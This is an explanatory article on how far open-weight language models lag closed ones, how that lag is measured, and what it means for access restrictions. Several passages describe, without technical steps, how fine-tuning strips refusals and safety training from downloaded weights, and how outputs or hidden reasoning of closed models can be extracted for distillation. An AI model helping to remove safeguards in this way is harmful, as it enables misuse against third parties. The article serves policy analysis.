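# The capability gap between open-weight and closed language models, and what it implies for access controls

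## What open-weight and closed models are, and what each allows

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model, such as Claude Opus 5.5 from the US company Anthropic, is one whose parameters stay with the developer, so people can use it only through the developer's service. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the best open-weight models and the best closed models. It matters for policy because developers and governments restrict who may use some abilities of closed models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and these restrictions have no effect on a comparable model that someone has already downloaded.

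### What weights are

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The function contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. In training, a program gradually changes these values, first until the model predicts its training text well, and later until it answers questions and carries out tasks the way the developer wants.

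A model's weights are stored as ordinary files. Amazon's programming model Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest official version takes up 626 GB, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick. Copying such files is very cheap, even though producing them is very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

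*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies, along with the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's structure, and enough code to compute the output probabilities for any input. In practice, developers make it easy to run the model. For example, the download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a few lines of Python that download the model and ask it a question.

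### What a holder of weights can do

A customer of a closed model sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The provider may add standing instructions that the customer never sees, filter what goes in and out, or connect the model to a search engine. As Michaelov and colleagues point out, the customer cannot tell which part of the result comes from the model and which from the system around it. The provider can also read the requests, refuse them, close the account, or change the model.

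Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without a provider seeing what they ask. This lets a hospital keep patient records in the building, but it also lets a criminal escape monitoring. The practical limit is hardware. Ergo needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for that model. People without such equipment can rent it or use a company that hosts open-weight models. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) suggests that outside hosting was part of the appeal of open weights for Moonshot AI, which ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Once the weights were public, other organisations could supply the computers.

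The holder can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what to allow and keep the resulting weights. With an open-weight model, the only limits are data, skill and computing power. Later training can be extensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Anyone with the K3 weights and enough computing power could in principle attempt the same.

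Retraining can also remove refusals. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with, say, attacking someone else's network, but this behaviour depends on the weights, which further training can change. Bengio and colleagues write that a malicious user can fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose, reverse the earlier safety training, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Removing Ergo's refusals took about a day. Amazon's licence forbids deliberately bypassing the safeguards, but KIberblick reported on December 2 that variants with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. A customer of a closed service can try to word a request to get past the safeguards but cannot alter the model, and the provider can respond when it notices.

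Finally, the holder can copy the model and keep it unchanged. This matters to scientists because closed models change and disappear. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got results that differed by up to 60% from those of the March versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

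### Open weights and open source

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reserves the term in the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can study and reproduce the training. Ai2's Olmo 3 and EleutherAI's Pythia meet that standard, but the best-known releases do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The distinction matters less for misuse, because running a model, retraining it and removing its refusals require only the weights and the code to run them.

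Open-weight releases also vary in how much of the data developers publish, and even more in their licences. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. DeepSeek's models come under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change and sell a model if they keep the licence notice. Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, then wrote its own for GLM-5.3 in August. The newer terms still let people run, fine-tune and sell the model, but a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it to outsiders as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

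Ergo shows several of these conditions at once. A company that hosts the model for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in twelve months, but a business that uses Ergo only inside its own products does not. A use policy applies to everyone. Downloading the model does not provide its fastest form. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that a "Turbo" mode, which produces about five times as much text per second as Amazon's standard service, runs on Amazon's own chips and is open only to a limited group of customers.

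It is uncertain how much these terms restrain anyone. A licence is a contract, and Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested much of what custom licences contain. An anonymous user who wants a model without refusals has very little reason to obey the terms, unlike a large hosting company.

### The main developers and releases

As of December 2026, the leading closed models come from Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT-6) and Google (Gemini 4). The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) placed Moonshot AI and Z.ai at the top by reputation; the other large developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Companies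 outside China that release weights include Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and the French company Mistral.

"Open" and "closed" describe models better than companies, because some companies release both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and Google publishes those of its Gemma models, but each keeps its strongest models closed.

The table gives a selection of releases, dated by when the weights came out. Those up to GLM-5.3 appear in Lambert's longer timeline.

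| Weights released | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | First entry in the timeline |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Largest version has 405 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of tests, according to Bengio and colleagues |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | The company's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019 |
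| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Available first as a service |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Weights followed two weeks after the announcement |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Available as a service from October 23 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | First among US open-weight models on the seven coding tests that Amazon (2026) reported |

Several 2026 models were available as a hosted service before anyone could download them. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5. The model was, in practice, closed until its weights were released.

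### Why nobody can undo a release

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which hinders casual users, who may not know where else to look. Removal does not stop a determined person, because anyone who downloaded the files earlier may still have them and may have posted them elsewhere.

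When the provider of a closed model discovers a weakness, it can change the service for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Companies that have built the old version into their products keep its flaws until they update, and people who prefer the old version because of its flaws never have to update.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have to take safety precautions before the first download. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights until August 28 for two extra weeks of safety evaluation. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI had cut back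 hacking data before releasing that model's weights.

Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, and would then be as hard to recall as open weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### The argument against restricting closed models

Together, these facts suggest that restrictions on closed models may achieve less than they appear to.

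1. Open-weight models reach the capabilities of closed models within months.
2. Adaptation shortens the wait.
3. People can remove the safeguards of open-weight models.
4. So restricting closed models protects little.

The first premise is that the lag is short, where lag means the time between a closed model first reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. General tests give this some support. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But the argument needs the lag to be short for the particular abilities that a restriction is meant to contain, and general tests may measure those poorly. The lag must also be short relative to closed models that their developers have not released to the public, since those are often the ones under restriction, and it must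 stay short in future.

Adaptation, in the second premise, means improving a finished model at a task by fine-tuning it or by giving it reference material, software tools, or more computation for each answer. The premise holds only if people other than the original developer can afford to make such improvements, and if the improvements extend to dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones. Users can adapt closed models too, at least by giving them tools, so an open-weight model has to match what the closed model could do with similar help.

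The third premise holds only if the people the restriction is meant to stop can use a method that removes refusals and leaves the model's abilities largely intact. The model must also already have the dangerous ability. If a developer has kept certain knowledge out of the training data, a model without refusals will attempt to answer but may answer badly.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with some further assumptions. One is that people shut out of a closed model would turn to an open-weight one and could run it. Another is that no other rule would stop them from getting it. A third is that the months before an open-weight model catches up matter little, which depends on what defenders could do in that time, such as how many software flaws they could repair.

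## How the lag is measured, and what the numbers say

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models either as a lag, in days or months, or as a score gap, the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on the same day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates both for December 3, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score of any publicly available model, 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best of any open-weight model, 337, so the score gap was 31 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

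For policy, a lag in months is usually more useful than a gap in points, because people can compare months with the time it takes to, say, repair a software flaw, while a gap of 31 points means little to anyone who does not know the scale. But a month of lag does not always represent the same difference in ability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on the group's own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A model four months behind at the faster pace is therefore missing nearly twice as much progress as one four months behind at the earlier pace. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier open-weight models, but added that "the months are denser now".

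The score gap can also mislead, because it can depend on a single exceptional model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, includes a test of how many issues a model can find. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5%, a gap of 25.9 points. The next-best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%, so without GPT-6 Astra the gap would have been 2.6 points.

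### Putting different tests on one scale

Most measurements of AI models start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is informative only for a while, because nearly every model fails it at first and nearly every leading model passes it a year or two later. Models released two years apart may therefore have no useful benchmark in common, which makes it hard to say when one caught up with the other.

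The combined indices solve this with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its simplest form. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

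P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty b has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal e^(θ − b), so each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task. For its charts, CAISI rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

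This method can link models that never took the same test. Suppose model A solves 73% of an easy benchmark and 27% of a hard one. A is then one unit above the easy tasks and one unit below the hard ones, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and solves 50% of it, which puts B one unit above A. The formula then predicts that B would solve 88% of the easy benchmark. With many models and benchmarks, no set of abilities and difficulties fits every result exactly, so a program searches for the set that fits best overall. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

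The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them can soon do most of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer.

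Only differences between scores on such a scale are meaningful. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI had to choose fixed points, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which is also an item response theory estimate, according to the company's *AI Trends*.

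All of these indices assume that one number can describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they made this assumption for simplicity. In their data, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An open-weight model could likewise be three months behind on a general index and much further behind at one skill.

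### Timing each threshold

A simpler method needs no statistical model. The researcher takes one benchmark and marks off scores at regular steps, such as every 5%. The lag at each mark is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, passed several marks that DeepSeek-R1 passed on January 20, 2025, which gives a lag of about 4.3 months at each of those marks.

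When an open-weight model passes several marks at once, the lag differs for each mark. The highest may have been set four months earlier and the lowest ten months earlier, with no open-weight model reaching either in the meantime. Open-weight models then took ten months to reach the lowest mark, but the new model is not ten months behind. Averages from this method therefore tend to be longer than the newest open-weight model's lag at release.

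The largest study of this kind, from 2026, covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings. Nine benchmarks were public, meaning anyone can look up the questions, and eight were private. The method works properly only if someone has run every important model on every benchmark. Nobody had done this, so the researchers had to decide for each crossing whether an untested model would probably have made it earlier. They gave most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it in a few cases where they thought it was too strict.

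### What the general estimates show

The table lists the main estimates for general ability. The lags run from about three months to about ten.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same index, January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months on average |
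| 2026 | Study of 17 benchmarks | Threshold crossings | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, on 15 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | 93 days |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on the Progress Index | 177 days |

Epoch AI's two averages are imprecise. The average lag reported as "3 months" in October 2025 was closer to three and a half, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For a time there was no gap, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

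The May 2026 estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores repeatedly, refitting the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it as caught up. This rule is generous to open-weight models, since one can score lower in 95% of trials and still count as caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

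The score gap from the same study also suggests that four months is a low estimate. It averaged 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11, and Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

CAISI based its figure on a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI found that the model had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. CAISI's separate scores help explain how both CAISI and Z.ai could have evidence for their views.

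| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

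All four models score near the top on the mathematics and science tests, so these tests can no longer separate them. PortBench still can. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on it, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was well below even Claude Opus 4.6. PortBench is also the only one of the four tests that CAISI keeps private, so no developer could have trained on it.

CAISI ran the closed models with the provider's outer filters switched off, to measure the most they could do. A member of the public would sometimes be refused, and so may get less help from these models than they are capable of giving.

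### How the lag grows between releases

When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, its lag was 64 days, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on September 1. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The lag rises by one day every day, whatever closed developers do, and falls only when someone releases a better open-weight model.

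An average over the whole cycle is therefore more informative than the figure for any one day. Let L be the lag on the day of release and R the number of days until the next open-weight model takes the lead. The lag climbs steadily from L to L + R, so its average is

L + R/2

Moonshot AI's last release interval gives a plausible value for R. Kimi K3's weights were due by July 27, 2026, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed about 100 days later. If the next leader also takes 100 days, the lag will grow from 64 days on release day to 164 days before it drops, and its average over the cycle will be 64 + 50 = 114 days. That is nearly four months, close to Epoch AI's average for early 2026, although the release-day lag was only two months. A developer announcing a new open-weight model will naturally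 quote the release-day lag, which is the lowest point of the cycle.

The lag also depends on the start and end dates chosen. It is 64 days if measured to the day Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 52 if measured to the day the company first offered the model as a hosted service. For access controls, the weight release is the right end date, because the model was closed until then.

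### Looking back and looking forward

The figures so far measure the lag backward, as the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals. Someone deciding whether to restrict a new closed model needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach what that closed model can do now. This lag has to be forecast, because nobody can measure it on the day of the decision.

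Once an open-weight model has caught up, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags differ only in the date assigned to them. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are the forward-looking lag for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025. Dating lags by the closed model's release can distort a trend, however. Among the newest closed models, only those matched quickly have a completed lag, so recent lags look too short. The 17-benchmark study avoided this by dating each lag to the open-weight release.

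The backward and forward lags also differ if open-weight and closed models improve at different speeds. Mozilla fitted trends to data on models' time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times that of the open-weight models. The horizon doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones.

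A ratio of 1.74 is log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.80 of a doubling. Looking back, the question is how long the closed models took to cover that distance:

0.80 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Looking forward, the open-weight models have to cover it at their own speed:

0.80 × 3.9 ≈ 3.1 months

Mozilla put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which at this ratio corresponds to about 7 hours for an open-weight model. Closed models had passed 7 hours about 4.4 months earlier, and open-weight models would pass 12 hours about 3.1 months later. A restriction could therefore offer protection for over a month less than the usual backward-looking estimate.

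The forward figure depends on the open-weight and closed trends both continuing unchanged. If they did, open-weight models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month and catch up in just under eleven months. Few would expect that, and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. The extrapolation is more reasonable over three months, but a single unusually good closed release would make it wrong.

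### Biases in the measurements

The best-documented bias makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. If a public benchmark's questions end up in the training data, or a developer trains on very similar tasks, the score rises more than the underlying ability. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do it more aggressively. The 17-benchmark study found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. PortBench's results also suggest that public tests understate the lag.

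Targeting of tests may not explain the whole difference, because the private benchmarks also cover different subjects: all three of the study's reasoning benchmarks were private. Some private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions. If that raised closed models' scores, the lag measured on private benchmarks is somewhat too long. But such effects would have to be large to reduce it from 8–10 months to 4–6.

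Poor hosting makes the lag look longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies run open-weight models with small, hard-to-notice faults that lower the scores. This affects private benchmarks most, so it may explain another part of the difference between public and private results. CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain its six-month figure.

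Luck also tends to lengthen the measured lag, because most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones. The first model to pass a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability, and the side with more models has more chances of such a score. Suppose five closed models all have a true score of 48% on some benchmark, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The chance that at least one of them scores above 50% is about 58%, compared with about 16% for a single open-weight model of the same ability. A closed model would probably pass 50% first, and the lag would then probably last until a better open-weight model was released.

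The lag looks longer than it is if the best open-weight model hasn't been tested, and shorter if the best closed model hasn't been. Epoch AI warned of the first problem in October 2025, when it did not yet have enough scores for gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2.

A comparison can also miss a closed model because its developer has not released it. Every figure in this section is based on public availability, except CAISI's individual scores for Mythos Preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It estimates that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the release of Claude Fable 5, the model whose level Amazon Ergo later reached. Counting from the end of Mythos's training would raise Ergo's lag on its release day from 175 days to about 289, if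 the two Claude models were equally capable. Open-weight developers also hold models back, though usually for less time, so comparing the dates when training finished would give a lag somewhere between those two figures.

This bias matters when measuring how long only governments and selected companies have an ability, because they may already be using models that have not been released to the public. It does not affect estimates of how long ordinary users wait, since they cannot use those models.

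Test targeting and unreleased models make the measured lag look shorter than it is, while poor hosting and luck make it look longer. The sizes of most of these effects are unknown, so no one can correct for them and calculate the true lag. The errors that make the lag look shorter are probably larger, judging by the CAISI results, which are free of the hosting problem and still show a wide difference on a non-public test.

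### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement remains even when the estimates are for the same model. For GLM-5.2, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the model matched GPT-5.4, while CAISI found a lag of about six months. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary more. On DeepSeek's own test results, as CAISI reads them, the model was level with closed models about two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months on its own tests, some of which are non-public.

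Estimates of the lag probably differ mainly because they use different tasks. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated the lag on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that it had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately in most other subjects. An index with a lot of coding will therefore show a shorter lag than one with little. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

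The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up, as the step from four months to six in Epoch AI's study showed. DeepSeek-R1 is another example. Raschka counts it as matching a closed model after 130 days, but Cloutier and colleagues averaged a different set of tests and found it still 12.1 points short of the leading closed model. On their measure, only the updated R1 of May 2025 closed the gap that o1-preview had opened 8.5 months earlier.

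### Whether the lag is changing

The measures also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Those that show it shrinking mostly cover coding and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that in each era open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before. In the current, agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6, compared with 8.5 months in the preceding reasoning era. The lag fell, but 6 months is well over half of 8.5, and three eras are very few data points for a trend. The same group still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests.

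In Raschka's release-day figures, the lag of leading open-weight releases rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The last figure is close to the first, so there was no steady decline over the whole period. CAISI's estimates fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 came out less than two months later, so the drop may reflect the difference between two developers more than a trend. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute also measured a narrower lag in cybersecurity in 2026 than in 2025.

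Other broad measures are flat. Dborin's average over the 18 benchmarks stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but that rise is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, so it shows no clear change. Epoch AI's score gap also fluctuated. Mozilla put it at five points on September 1, 2026, compared with the average of eight earlier in the year, but a figure for one day depends on who released a model last.

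The 17-benchmark study found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests. The public and private sets had no benchmarks in common, which makes it less likely that a few odd tests produced the pattern. But the study did not include the stronger open-weight models released in the second half of 2026, which could have reversed the trend.

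Dborin's article also shows why such trends should be extended with caution. In June 2026, a straight line through the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted the prediction, partly because the average over the separate benchmarks showed no such decline. A post from the same month, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, plotted the lag on the ECI and did not find the same collapse. Raschka later measured a lag of 93 days for December 3, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

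## Why open-weight models keep catching up, and what could widen the gap

Open-weight models have stayed within months of closed ones, although most of their developers have much less money and far fewer chips. Several things probably help them keep up: the same capability costs less to build every year, methods spread, some developers train on closed models' answers, and closed developers are slower to release what they build. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than others.

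### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Once one company has built a model with some ability, the next can usually match it for less. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely from case to case. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

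These figures describe the cost of running a model, but a developer that wants to catch up must also train one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much less computation training needed as the methods and data available to anyone improved. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and newer data cut it by a factor of 12. The two effects hardly interacted, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

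That is too slow to explain a lag of a few months. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. At 1.9-fold a year, it would need about 3.6 years of progress before it could train a model as good as the leader's current one. Even at 13-fold a year, it would need about eleven months. Either the followers' training runs are closer in size to the leaders' than their total computing power suggests, or other causes explain much of the catching up. The first is possible because the leaders also use computing power to serve many more customers. Patel and Han's result also comes from very small models. They warn that data quality may matter less for large ones, and that much of the research on model design served to make larger training runs possible.

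### Published methods, staff and suppliers

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one closed developer makes a research advance and pulls ahead, and the others then work out what it did and reproduce it. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, are an example. OpenAI had published research on rewarding the individual steps of a solution before it released o1-preview in September 2024, and by the middle of that year every major laboratory was publishing work on using more computation per answer. Competitors therefore knew roughly which methods to try. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview and published a paper on how it trained the model, which gave later developers a starting point.

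Open-weight models also catch up more easily when the leading developer is focused on something other than capability. After GPT-4, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score in December 2024.

Evidence that staff carry methods from one company to another is mostly anecdotal. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023 and released an open-weight model that September. For Z.ai, Lambert, writing about GLM-5.3 in August 2026, gave more weight to the company's close ties to Tsinghua University, where many of China's best computer scientists work. Lambert also pointed to American data companies that sell Chinese developers reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. These may include many of the same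 environments that American laboratories buy. The size of this trade is not publicly known.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With a closed teacher, the process is roughly this:

1. The developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, often in areas where the student is weak.
2. The teacher answers them through its developer's service.
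3. Software throws away the bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. Further training makes the student more likely to produce the answers that remain.
5. The developer tests the student and repeats the process on whatever it still gets wrong.

The fourth step minimises the quantity

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to each token. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training mostly changes the student where it would have answered differently. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that the teacher wrote the text.

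Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible token. A customer of a closed service usually sees only the chosen tokens, and often not the reasoning that led to the answer. That reasoning is valuable because a student can learn the steps from it. Lambert mentions a recent paper that showed simple ways to extract it from closed models, and wonders why US labs have not fixed the problem faster.

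### Allegations and countermeasures

Developers routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. The same month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Washington think tank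 CNAS (2026) claimed more broadly that Chinese developers build their models by distilling US ones, smuggling chips and using data centres abroad.

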